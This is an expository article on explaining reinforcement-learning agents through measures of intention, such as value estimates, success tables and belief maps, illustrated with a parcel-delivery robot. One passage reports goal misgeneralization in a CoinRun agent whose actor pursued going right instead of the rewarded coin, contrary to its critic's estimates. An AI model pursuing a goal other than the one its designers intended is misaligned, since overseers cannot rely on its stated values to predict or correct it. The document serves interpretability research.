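# Measuring intention in learned agents and using it to explain their decisions

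## Intentions, goals and learned agents: the ideas needed

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. One branch covers agents, which are programs or robots that act in an environment over many steps, and aims to explain what an agent was trying to achieve. People usually explain one another's actions by naming an intention. An agent that learned its behaviour by trial and error has no obvious record of its intentions, so researchers have proposed numbers meant to indicate whether the agent, in a given situation, intends to reach a given goal. Such a number may come from the agent's own predictions of reward, from a record of the future situations behind those predictions, or from an outside observer's estimate of how likely the agent is to reach the goal.

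Judging such a number requires some terms from reinforcement learning, which is used to train most of these agents, and from the philosophy and psychology of action, where the word "intention" comes from.

### States, actions, rewards and a small robot

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. At each step the agent is in a *state*, a description of everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designer assigns to certain events to mark them as good or bad. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy can be deterministic (always go left in this state) or random (go left three times in four). A random policy is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s.

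The standard mathematical model of such a task is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and usually a rule for rewards. It is called "Markov" because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. The policy, which describes how the agent chooses its actions, is not part of the model.

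A robot that delivers parcels will serve as the example from here on. Each episode, or run, starts in a hall.

| Where the robot is | What it does | Probability that it does this | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Goes left | 0.75 | Parcel room with probability 0.8, dead end with 0.2 |
| Hall | Goes right | 0.25 | Charger |
| Parcel room | Delivers | 0.9 | Delivery, reward 1 |
| Parcel room | Leaves | 0.1 | Charger |

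The third column is the robot's policy, and the fourth is part of the Markov decision process. Delivery, the dead end and the charger all end the episode, but only delivery earns a reward. Entering the parcel room earns no reward, so the room could be useful to the robot only as a step towards something else.

The *value* of a state is the total reward that the agent will collect from there onwards, on average, if it keeps to its policy. A *Q-value* is the same quantity for a state together with a first action. The two are tied together:

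Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [reward + V(s′)], summed over the possible next states s′

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

Many systems also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that an earlier reward counts for more than the same reward later. The parcel robot never takes more than two actions in an episode, so its rewards can count in full.

An agent in training rarely knows the probabilities in these formulas. It has to learn *value estimates* from experience, and one common way is to correct an old estimate slightly after every step:

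Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ and a′ are the next state and the next action, and α is a small learning rate. Suppose the robot begins with every estimate at 0 and α at 0.1. Its first delivery raises the estimate for delivering from 0 to 0.1, and its second raises it to 0.19. The estimate for going left in the hall does not move at all on the first successful run, because at that moment the robot has not yet learned that anything good happens in the parcel room. On the second it creeps up to 0.01. Knowledge of the reward seeps backwards in this way, from the event that earns it to the choices that lead there. (Q-learning, a popular variant, replaces Q(s′, a′) with the highest Q-value available in s′. It therefore estimates what the agent would earn by acting for the best from then on, which can differ from what the agent in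 fact tends to do.)

A value estimate describes only how much reward an agent expects. An estimate of 0.6 could come from a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or a 60% chance of a reward of 1, and it doesn't show how the agent expects to get that reward.

### Belief, desire and intention

An agent's reward does not fully capture what people ordinarily mean by a desire, nor does a high value estimate capture what they mean by an intention. *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005) reviews the psychology of how ordinary people reason about minds. It reports that people treat desires as representing the end someone strives for and beliefs as representing the path to it. People can desire many things, including other people's actions, but they can intend only their own actions. A desire is typically an input to reasoning, and an intention is its output ("I intend to do A because I want O"). An intention also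 brings a commitment to act, which a desire alone does not. For example, someone may want both to deliver a parcel and to rest, but if they intend to deliver it now, they have already decided between the two.

Calling an action intentional requires still more. Malle lists five conditions that people apply: the person had a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action would lead to it, an intention to perform the action, the skill to perform it, and an awareness of fulfilling the intention while acting. These conditions describe people's concept of intentional action and may not match what happens in anyone's head. Still, a single number for intentionality would have to represent all five. A learned agent might easily meet the skill condition, but it is hard to say what would count as meeting the awareness condition.

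Another distinction, from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), is between an intention for the future and the intention with which someone acts. "The robot intends to deliver a parcel" describes an intention for the future, which the robot could have before it moves. "The robot went left in order to deliver a parcel" gives the intention with which it acted. A person can have one without the other. Someone who plans to post a letter tomorrow has an intention for the future but may be doing nothing about it today.

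Michael Bratman built his theory of intention, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), largely on intentions for the future, which he saw as parts of plans. A person who has settled on going to Paris next week stops weighing up the alternatives unless something new turns up, starts working out how to get there, and turns down invitations that clash. Merely wanting to go to Paris has none of these effects. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned the idea into a formal logic for artificial agents in "Intention is choice with commitment" (1990). Roughly, an agent in their logic has a persistent goal if it has chosen the goal, believes it has not yet achieved it, and will not give it up until it believes that it has succeeded or never can. A looser version also lets the agent drop the goal when the reason for having it lapses. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024),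 a preprint on explaining agents through their intentions, adopts their definition almost unchanged, defining an intention as an active, persistent goal that the agent has chosen and committed to.

The parcel robot does rather badly by that standard. Its policy depends only on the current state, so it has no memory of having gone left to get a parcel. One time in ten it leaves the parcel room without delivering, although nothing prevents it from doing so. A person who did that would have dropped an intention without either of the grounds that Cohen and Levesque allow. The other nine times, the robot behaves exactly as a committed agent would. Methods based on observing an agent use a high probability of reaching the goal as a substitute for commitment, and it is disputed whether that is enough to make the attribution of intention true.

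### Intentions in the code, and agents without them

The intentions of some artificial agents are easy to identify because a programmer has built them in. In the belief-desire-intention architecture, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed in the 1990s, an agent keeps its beliefs, desires and current intentions in separate stores, along with a library of plans. A parcel robot might hold the beliefs "a parcel is waiting" and "the parcel room is to the left", and the desires "deliver parcels" and "stay charged". With a full battery, it would adopt delivery as its current intention, fetch the matching plan (go left, pick up the parcel, deliver it) and follow the plan until it succeeded or failed. Anyone could find out what the robot intended by printing the contents of its intention store.

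*Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* describes the behaviour of such agents as immediately transparent, since their rules are already written in terms of goals, plans and intentions. That is partly right, but printing out a variable named "intention" helps explain an agent's behaviour only if the rest of the program uses that variable.

Training by reward leaves no such store, only a table of Q-values or the weights of a neural network. The same preprint calls an agent opaque if outsiders cannot access its policy or if the policy is too complex to follow, as with deep neural networks. Opacity makes the problem worse but isn't its root cause. The parcel robot's whole policy fits in one column of a small table that anyone can read, and nothing in that column is labelled "intention" either. The 0.25 for going right is compatible with several explanations. The robot may have some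 use for the charger. Training may have stopped early and left some exploration, in which a learning agent tries apparently worse actions to discover better ones. The robot may also be responding to its battery level, which the table leaves out.

Even sympathetic researchers differ on how much to claim for such agents. The 2024 preprint argues that AI systems lack consciousness and so have no beliefs, desires or intentions, but it recommends talking as if they did because this helps people predict them. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) is more guarded. It allows that not every agent has explicit intentions, and proposes judging an attribution of intention by whether it is useful, reliable and interpretable.

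### Why explanations name a purpose

Even when a full list of what an agent does in each state is available, intentions can help explain its behaviour, as they do when people explain their own. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, an earlier version of the work on policy graphs, in which a cook is asked why there is a pot on the hob. "Because the pot was full and the hob was free" may be true, and may even be a good statistical predictor, since cooks who fill pots tend to put them on hobs, but it explains little. "Because I am making pasta carbonara, and for that I need to boil water" is a *teleological explanation*, one that explains an action by the purpose it serves. It also tells the listener what to expect next (pasta will go into the water) and what would make the cook stop (a change of menu).

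Older methods for explaining learned agents mostly produced answers of the first kind. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues quote a delivery robot's explanation that it moves north when it is south of the delivery area and has the part. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), a short doctoral abstract, illustrates the weakness of such answers with a self-driving car that brakes hard and stops as another vehicle merges into its path. The car could have slowed down gently, or kept its speed and expected the other driver to yield. The answer "another vehicle was merging" would be true in all three cases, so it cannot explain why the car braked hard.

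Malle's research gives this argument most of its empirical backing. On his account, people explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, as they would explain any physical event, and intentional behaviour mainly by the agent's *reasons*. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, illustrate the difference with a pair of sentences. Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well. Anne was nervous about her results because she wanted to do well. The words after "because" are identical, but only in the first sentence did Anne choose to do something for the sake of doing well. A reason explanation has a small argument behind it:

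- X wanted outcome O.
- X believed that action A leads to O.
- Therefore X intended to do A.

It also presupposes that the agent had the reason in mind, so it makes no sense to say "Anne invited Ben because he had helped her paint her room, though she didn't know that he had."

People usually explain what someone did on purpose by giving that person's reasons. Malle called reasons the default, at about 80% of explanations of intentional behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, citing other work of his, put the figure at three in four. People sometimes instead cite a *causal history*, meaning what led to the reasons (Anne invited Ben because she is friendly), or an *enabling factor* that made success possible (a player hit her free throws because she had practised all week).

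That average combines people's explanations of their own behaviour with their explanations of other people's, and Malle, Knobe and Nelson found that reasons are more prominent in the first kind. In the first of their six studies, 139 students wrote down explanations they remembered giving, and coders sorted the answers. For intentional behaviour, students gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories when explaining themselves, but 0.70 reasons and 1.14 causal histories when explaining others. Malle, Knobe and Nelson point out that this study drew unusually many causal histories. But across all six studies, going by the published averages, reasons made up 68 to 85% of the two kinds together when people explained themselves, and only 38 to 71% when they explained others. Anyone explaining a robot from the outside is explaining another's behaviour, so "three in four" is somewhat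 too high for robots.

A second problem is that Malle counts beliefs as reasons, as well as goals. In five of the six studies, people explaining their own actions cited more beliefs than desires (in the remaining one the two were level). By his rules, "Because the pot was full" is a reason as long as the cook knew that the pot was full. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues class the delivery robot's answer about moving north with the explanations that people give for unintentional behaviour, but if a person gave that answer, Malle's scheme would count it as a belief reason for an intentional act. So his percentages show that people explain deliberate actions by what the agent had in mind, but not that they name a goal three times out of four.

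Another of Malle's observations rescues the argument. People can cite a single reason because they trust the listener to supply the rest. If one cook tells another that the pot was full, the other will infer that the goal was to make dinner. A learned agent shares no such background with the listener, who will assume it wanted whatever a person would have wanted. *Policy Graphs and Intention* gives the example of a cleaning robot that stops cleaning and goes away. An onlooker will readily suppose that its battery is low and that it has gone to recharge, which could be wrong. An explanation of a learned agent's behaviour therefore has to state the goal, which people usually leave unsaid with each other, and somebody has to check that the stated goal is correct.

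Some evidence also suggests that people look for purposes in machines, whether or not anyone offers them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, a survey that draws on the social sciences, cites an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Malle that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. More direct evidence comes from *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior (2025)*, whose title summarizes its finding. In a first survey, 54 people explained what self-driving cars had done in 14 scenarios. In a second, 356 people rated such explanations for complexity, quality and trustworthiness. People may still attribute the wrong purpose to a machine, even if they expect explanations in those terms.

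### Two things called "belief"

In everyday explanations, a belief belongs to the person who acts. "She rushed off because she thought she was late" is a good explanation even if she had plenty of time. Research on measuring intention uses "belief" for two different quantities, and confusing them causes problems.

A *learned expectation* is what training has led the agent to predict. A Q-value is a learned expectation about reward. Alongside Q-values, some methods have the agent learn a *belief map*, a table of how often it expects to visit each future state and action. Learned expectations are part of the agent and, like a person's beliefs, can be wrong.

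The other is an *observer's estimate*, a probability that an outsider computes from watching the agent. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues mean this kind when they write of compiling observations into beliefs. They count what the agent did in each kind of situation and what happened next, then arrange the frequencies in a policy graph, a network of simplified states. Their method needs no access to the agent's internals.

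Suppose the parcel robot trained in a building where going left always led to the parcel room. It has since moved to the building in the table, where going left succeeds with probability 0.8, but it has stopped learning, so its learned expectation of reaching the parcel room is still 1. An observer who logs 20 left turns and counts 15 arrivals will estimate 0.75. This estimate is off because the sample is small, so more logging will bring it closer to 0.8. More logging won't correct the robot's expectation, which is wrong because the robot learned it in a different building.

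The two are easiest to confuse when an explanation is written in the first person. For example, the policy-graph method can answer how the agent believes it can fulfil a desire, but the answer consists of paths from the observer's records. For the parcel robot, it would be that going left has usually led to the parcel room. That is sound evidence about the building and the robot's habits, but it doesn't show that the robot expects anything, because a robot with only a rule for choosing actions and no predictions could have produced the same log.

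## Value estimates and belief maps: what the agent expects to happen

A robot's learned Q-values predict how much reward it will receive, but an explanation of what the robot expects has to name an event, such as a delivery. In one special case, the predicted reward equals the probability of the event.

### When a value is a probability

Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, that nothing else earns or costs anything, and that later rewards count in full. Every episode then totals either 1 or 0, so the average total is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal:

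V(s) = 1 · P(goal) + 0 · P(no goal) = P(goal)

The parcel robot meets these conditions. The parcel room has a value of 0.9, going left in the hall has a value of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the hall has a value of 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54. The robot delivers in 54% of all episodes, and in 72% of those in which it goes left.

These figures are estimates based on how the robot actually behaves, including leaving the parcel room empty-handed one time in ten. Q-learning assumes the robot will make the best later choices, so it gives going left a value of 0.8, the probability of a delivery if the robot never left empty-handed. That value is correct under this assumption, but it overstates how likely this robot is to deliver.

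This reading fails when future rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-learning estimate for going left drops from 0.8 to 0.72, because the delivery comes one step later. By coincidence, 0.72 is also the undiscounted estimate for the robot that sometimes walks out. Someone who finds 0.72 in a Q-table therefore can't tell whether the robot is unreliable in the parcel room or discounts future rewards.

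The value estimate also depends on the size of the rewards. If a delivery earned 10, going left would be worth 8 to the undiscounted Q-learner, and dividing by 10 would recover the probability. Penalties make the probability harder to recover. If a delivery earned 1 and the dead end earned −1, going left would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as a 60% chance of delivery with no penalty for failing. If the robot could deliver several parcels in one episode, earning 1 for each, its value estimate would be the expected number of deliveries, which can exceed 1.

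Q-learning also tends to overestimate the value of actions. If two actions are each truly worth 0.5, and the agent's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the higher estimate will be 0.6 three times out of four. Q-learning uses the higher estimate, so it uses 0.55 on average, and it passes this inflated value back to earlier states. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, reduces this bias by keeping two Q-tables and using one to pick the action and the other to value it.

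### Turning Q-values into percentages

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) wanted robots to give lay people a probability of success instead of a Q-value, and tried three ways of estimating that probability.

The simplest method is to count. The robot records how often it took each action in each state and how often the episode then ended at the goal, and it divides the second number by the first. The memory this needs grows with the number and length of the episodes.

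A cheaper way is to learn a success table alongside the Q-table, with nearly the same update rule:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α · [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The table holds value estimates for an undiscounted reward of 1 at the goal, so it meets the conditions above by design. For the parcel robot, the entry for going left would settle around 0.72 no matter which rewards the robot learned from.

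Their remaining method needs no extra memory, because it converts the Q-values directly. If only the goal pays, with reward R, and it lies n actions away, then Q is roughly R · γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. Solving for n gives the robot's distance from the goal. Cruz and colleagues rescale this distance into a percentage:

P̂ = (1 − σ) · [½ · log₁₀(Q / R) + 1], cut off at 0 and 1

In the formula, σ is the probability that an action goes astray. Cruz and colleagues chose the logarithm's shape to match the curves that the other two methods produced, and did not derive it from probability theory. With γ at 0.9, the formula would give 77% for a robot that never fails but is ten actions from the goal. For the parcel robot's discounted 0.72, it gives 93%, or 74% with σ at 0.2. The 74% counts the dead end twice, because the Q-value already reflects it.

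Cruz and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated robot that had to cross a floor of six rooms. Two routes led to the goal, and each of the four rooms along the way had an exit that ended the episode with a penalty of 1. They trained 20 robots for 300 episodes, once with reliable moves and once with 10% of moves going astray. The table gives each method's mean squared error against the counts, over the three actions available in the starting room. The last row is a control, for which they added 20% random noise to the counts.

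| Method | Reliable moves | 10% of moves go astray |
|---|---|---|
| Success table | 0.0110 to 0.0178 | 0.0153 to 0.0171 |
| Formula applied to Q-values | 0.0065 to 0.0095 | 0.0045 to 0.0068 |
| Counts with added noise | 0.0187 to 0.0245 | 0.0166 to 0.0271 |

The formula looks best here. Its error of 0.0065 corresponds to a typical gap of about 8 percentage points, while the success table did slightly worse than the noise for one action. But the counts are a questionable standard, because they start at the first episode and never reset, so they still include all the failures from before the robot had learned its way around. Cruz and colleagues attribute the success table's higher figures to its lack of a discount, which makes the agent "more foresighted". The counts have no discount either, so it seems more likely that the success table reflected the trained robot's performance while early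 failures still lowered the counts' estimates.

The paper's appendix shows a worse problem. In one of the middle rooms, going left takes the robot straight out of the exit. Since moves go astray only one time in ten, the chance of success after going left cannot be above 10%. The counts gave 4.76%, the success table 14.60% and the formula 22.67%. (Putting the paper's average Q-value, 0.1202, into the formula gives 49%. The published figure is presumably an average over 20 separate robots, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of an average.) The three methods agreed much better for going right, the sensible move, at 86.91%, 93.75% and 85.93%. So the formula is roughly right about the action the robot takes but badly wrong about the one it avoids, which is the one a person is asking about when they say "why didn't you go left?"

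Cruz and colleagues also applied the formula to a robot arm that sorted six objects using camera images. After 300 episodes, the formula gave the arm a 59% chance of sorting everything if it grabbed an object, against 38% if it moved left. They did not compare these figures with how often the arm finished. The arm earned a reward of 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, a total of 3, and the 59% is consistent with a Q-value of about 0.45 out of that 3. But an arm that expected to place one object correctly and then achieve nothing more would have a Q-value of about 0.4, and the formula would give it a 56% chance of finishing when its real chance was zero.

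A small real-world trial had one user, and Cruz and colleagues call for proper studies with people. The success table is the best of their three methods to build on. Its main weakness is that someone has to choose the goal before training starts.

### When the policy and the value network disagree

Inferring an agent's expectations from its value estimates makes most sense if the agent uses those estimates to choose actions. A Q-learning agent does, since it picks the action with the highest Q-value. Many other agents have two networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates values. The critic guides the actor during training, but after training the actor chooses actions without it.

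In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a coin worth 10 always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. To find out what the critic had learned to value, they compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

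They then made the end wall permeable. The designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the critic's estimate typically peaked when the agent was just short of the wall. An agent acting on those estimates would have stopped there or come back. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, the actor took it straight through and kept going right.

Relying on the critic to explain this agent's behavior would have led to the wrong conclusion that it was trying to reach the wall. But no training level had a permeable wall, and in ordinary levels going right led to both the wall and the coin, so the mismatch could have stayed hidden as long as the levels stayed the same.

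Follow-up work has mostly tried to make agents pursue the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) had the agent learn several hypotheses about the reward, and *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) used feedback from a language model. Neither addresses the mismatch between actor and critic. The practical lesson from 2021 is still that anyone explaining an actor-critic agent should check the critic's estimates against what the agent does before treating them as its reasons.

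### What a Q-value leaves out

Even when an agent does act on its Q-values, each one is a single number that summarizes many possible futures. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to show which states an agent expected to pass through when it preferred one action to another. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, they first proved that Q-values cannot provide this information.

The proof uses a small task in which the agent moves twice, going up or down each time. Going up twice or down twice gives a reward of 2, and switching direction gives 1. The task is deterministic and undiscounted, so for an optimal agent the start has a value of 2 and both first moves have a Q-value of 2. The value of the start is the same whether the agent will go up twice or down twice, so nobody can infer from it which route the agent expects to take. In a longer chain of such choices, the Q-values of individual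 actions have the same problem, because several different later states could account for them.

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), Yau and colleagues state their theorem for any task with more than one optimal policy, and conclude that explanations of this kind are impossible after the fact. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper, one referee objected that the proof is a single counterexample, which shows that the expected future can't always be recovered, but not that it never can. The referee was right. If an agent's two best actions are to go through two doors into the same room, it has several optimal policies, but they all lead to that room next.

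In another way the theorem is too narrow, because Q-values don't show what the agent expects to happen even when there is no tie. The parcel robot's 0.72 could mean either of two things, though going left is clearly its best move. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can go down and collect four coins, worth 1 each, one after another, or go up and collect a single treasure worth 4 at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are close, at 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up, and neither shows whether the reward arrives gradually or all at once.

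The theorem rules out recovering the future from Q-values alone. An observer who also has the policy and the transition probabilities can calculate it. The table that introduced the parcel robot contains both, which give a probability of 0.72 that the robot will deliver after going left, 0.08 that it will leave the parcel room and 0.2 that it will hit the dead end. In the up-and-down task, an observer who sees the policy also sees how the agent breaks the tie.

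That calculation shows what will happen, though, and the agent's Q-values may rest on something else. If it learned from unlucky or unrepresentative experience, its Q-values reflect that experience, and the true probabilities won't reveal it. This is the gap that Yau and colleagues can fairly claim to fill, and they fill it by keeping an extra record during training. (Strictly, the record need not be made at the time. Someone who had saved every step of the training in order could replay it and build the record afterwards.)

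### The belief map

The extra record is the belief map, H. For each state s and action a, H(s, a) is a table with one entry for every state-action pair the agent might reach later. Each entry is the number of times the agent expects to visit that pair, with later visits discounted like later rewards. The current state and action count as the first visit.

The agent updates the map whenever it updates a Q-value. For Q-learning the two rules are:

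Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · [1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, s′, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The second rule has the same form as the first, with this table in place of the reward. For agents that learn only from complete episodes, Yau and colleagues use the discounted count of visits over the rest of the episode. They also give a version with two maps for double Q-learning.

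The parcel robot starts training with all entries at 0 and α at 0.1. On its first successful run, the map for going left gains 0.1 for "hall, goes left" and nothing else, because the map for the parcel room is still empty. The robot then delivers, and the map for delivering gains 0.1 for delivering. On the second run, the map for going left gains 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for delivering. As expected, the Q-value for going left is also 0.01 at that point.

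After long training, the map for going left settles near the values below. The dead end has its own row because it is a result rather than a choice. Yau and colleagues also gave the results of a card game their own rows.

| Entry in the map for going left | Q-learning, no discount | Estimates that follow the robot's habits, no discount | Q-learning, discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, goes left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
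| Hall, goes right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parcel room, delivers | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Parcel room, leaves | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Dead end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Q-value for going left | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The last two columns have the same Q-value but different maps, which resolves the earlier puzzle about 0.72. A robot whose map has 0.08 for leaving expects to walk out now and then, while one whose map has 0 doesn't expect to walk out at all. In the second case, the 0.72 comes from discounting.

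In each column, multiplying every entry by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value. Since only delivering pays, the sum here has just one term. Yau and colleagues' second theorem says that this holds for any table-based agent at every moment of training, provided that both tables start at zero and that the reward depends only on the state and action. The proof is by induction. At the start, both sides are 0. Now suppose that the match holds before some update. Multiplying the new map by the rewards, R, gives

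H_new(s, a) · R = (1 − α) · H(s, a) · R + α · [1(s, a) · R + γ · H(s′, a*) · R]

= (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a*)]

and the last line is the new Q-value. The match therefore survives every update, including updates based on misleading experience. If the Q-values are wrong, the map is wrong in a way that accounts for them.

The zero start matters because the proof requires the two sides to agree before the first update. Designers sometimes set Q-values high initially to encourage exploration. If the robot's Q-values started at 1 and its map at 0, the gap would shrink only as the robot revisited each state. With α at 0.1, about 12% of the gap would remain after 20 updates, even if the values for later states already matched. States that the robot rarely visits could stay mismatched indefinitely.

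Yau and colleagues used the match to check their programs and confirmed numerically that it held in every experiment. But it is also weaker evidence than it looks, because entries with no reward drop out of the sum. Someone could write 0.7 for the parcel robot's dead end and the match would still hold. The reason to trust those entries is that they come from the same updates as the rest, which the multiplication doesn't test.

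The guarantee does not hold for deep neural networks. Networks start from random weights, so the Q-values and the map do not agree at the outset. The induction step also fails, because adjusting a network's weights for one state changes its output for others, and these changes will differ between the Q-value network and the map network. Yau and colleagues train the map network anyway, but warn that it could attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

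The map is also large. A table-based agent with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 Q-values, but its complete belief map has 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million entries. Yau and colleagues say that the method suits small problems whose states are easy to picture. For larger problems they suggest, but did not test, mapping a short list of human concepts instead of raw states. An explanation of a chess program's move might then cite a pinned knight that the program expects later.

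### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

Their first test problem was a simplified game of blackjack, in which a player draws cards ("hits") or stops ("sticks") and loses by going over 21. They trained an agent for 500,000 games. When the agent held 10 and the dealer showed 7, the agent's map for hitting had one peak at the starting hand, which every continuation has to pass through, and another at 20, because so many cards count as 10. The totals in between had smaller entries. Yau and colleagues took the map to show that the agent meant to keep hitting until its total was high enough, as a competent player would.

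The belief map revealed more about a deliberately handicapped agent, which learned from a small, fixed set of stored experience (a *replay buffer*). This agent was overcautious and stuck too early. With a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, its map for hitting showed far too many games ending above 21. No single card can take a hand of 7 over 21, so the agent's mistake was about what would happen after the next card. A chart of its preferred actions would not have shown this. The mistaken expectation gives a reason for the agent's caution, and presumably arose because too many of the stored games had gone bust.

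The handicapped agent also shows the limits of the paper's phrase "intended outcomes". It expected to go bust but certainly wasn't trying to. The belief map records the outcomes the agent expects, both good and bad, so we also need the rewards to tell which of them the agent might be aiming at.

Cartpole is a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. Yau and colleagues divided the positions and speeds into 162 coarse cells and found that the belief maps were more spread out than the cart's actual path, which was the same on every run from the same start. They attributed this to the coarse cells, which make many slightly different situations look identical to the agent. Those situations lead to different futures, so the agent expects a mixture of them. A mismatch between map and behaviour can therefore come from an imprecise view of the present, even if the agent has no false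 belief about how the world works.

In the taxi problem, an agent drives around a small grid, picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. Early in a trip, the map showed several possible routes at once, with the outward and return journeys overlaid, but it narrowed to a single shortest path as the taxi approached the goal. Yau and colleagues read the colours as the agent's confidence that it will visit each square, which is correct only without a discount. Their main text gives the discount factor as 1, but their supplement gives 0.9. At 0.9, a square the taxi is certain to reach in ten steps would have an entry of only 0.35.

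Subtracting the map for the second-best action from the map for the best one shows how the agent's expected visits differ between the two. For the parcel robot, going left instead of right adds an expected 0.8 deliveries and 0.2 dead ends, and removes a guaranteed trip to the charger. In the taxi problem, the subtraction showed two different routes that were equally good, a natural case of the tie in the first theorem. In another position, it showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was.

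Each such explanation describes one particular agent. In the cartpole supplement, an agent trained on complete episodes preferred to move right in one state, because moving left risked drifting to the edge. A Q-learning agent in the same state preferred to move left, because moving right risked failure. Both maps may well accurately record what each agent had learned. Yau and colleagues caution that an explanation of one agent may not apply to another, even if the two were trained similarly.

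They did not show their maps to any users. In the NeurIPS reviews, a referee asked who the explanations were for and what evidence there was that they helped. Evidence from other work on contrastive explanations is discouraging. The user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, and that complete ones were never worse, at least when they were reasonably short.

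Another referee asked how anyone could show that a map was wrong, and suggested testing the method on an agent whose intent was known in advance, or using the map to change an agent's behaviour. The handicapped blackjack player comes closest to such a test. Its flaw was known beforehand and the map pointed to it, but this is a single example that was built for the purpose.

### Older ways to get the same information

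Peter Dayan introduced an earlier table of expected visits, the *successor representation*, in "Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning" (1993). For each state, it lists the expected discounted number of future visits to every other state, and multiplying it by the rewards gives the state's value. It is useful because it separates where the agent will go from what it will earn there. If the parcel robot's designer raised the reward for a delivery to 5, the undiscounted Q-learner's map would give the new value of going left, 0.8 × 5 = 4, with no further training.

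The belief map is a successor representation for pairs of states and actions. Yau and colleagues added a strict coupling to the Q-values, so that both are learned from the same experiences, in the same order, with the same learning rate and the same assumed next action. A successor representation that the agent learned separately could converge to the same values, but until then it would have its own errors, which wouldn't explain the errors in the Q-values.

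The same arithmetic can describe an observer's beliefs as well as the agent's. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses expected discounted counts to represent what a person thinks an AI system did, given the part of its behaviour that the person could see.

A stronger alternative is *forward simulation*, running the agent's policy in a model of the environment and noting what happens. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) developed this approach for an agent crossing a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. Their method takes the transition probabilities as given or learns them with a separate model. It then translates the simulated states into terms a user would recognise, such as "next to the monster".

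They also answer questions of the form "why did you do this and not that?" The user describes an alternative, such as going right until the wall and then up. The method adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user mentioned, and the bonus shrinks with distance from the agent's current state. It then simulates the original and altered policies and reports the consequences that only one of them has. In a pilot survey, 82 people looked at example explanations for the grid and tended to prefer those about the whole policy to those about the next action alone.

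Van der Waa and colleagues suggest keeping the answer short by following the most probable transition at each step. This can mislead, because the most probable path after the parcel robot goes left leads to the parcel room and then to a delivery, but the robot fails to deliver 28% of the time. They also mention computing every path and its probability, which for the parcel robot would give the belief map's values of 0.72, 0.08 and 0.2.

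The referee who had objected to the first theorem thought simulating the agent was "a pretty easy thing to do" and asked what the belief map added. Yau and colleagues' reply included the comparison with the handicapped blackjack player, whose map differs from the results of a simulation with properly dealt cards. The referee accepted that this could happen but replied, in what seems a fair objection, that the case was engineered and that more experiments were needed to show that the difference mattered in realistic settings.

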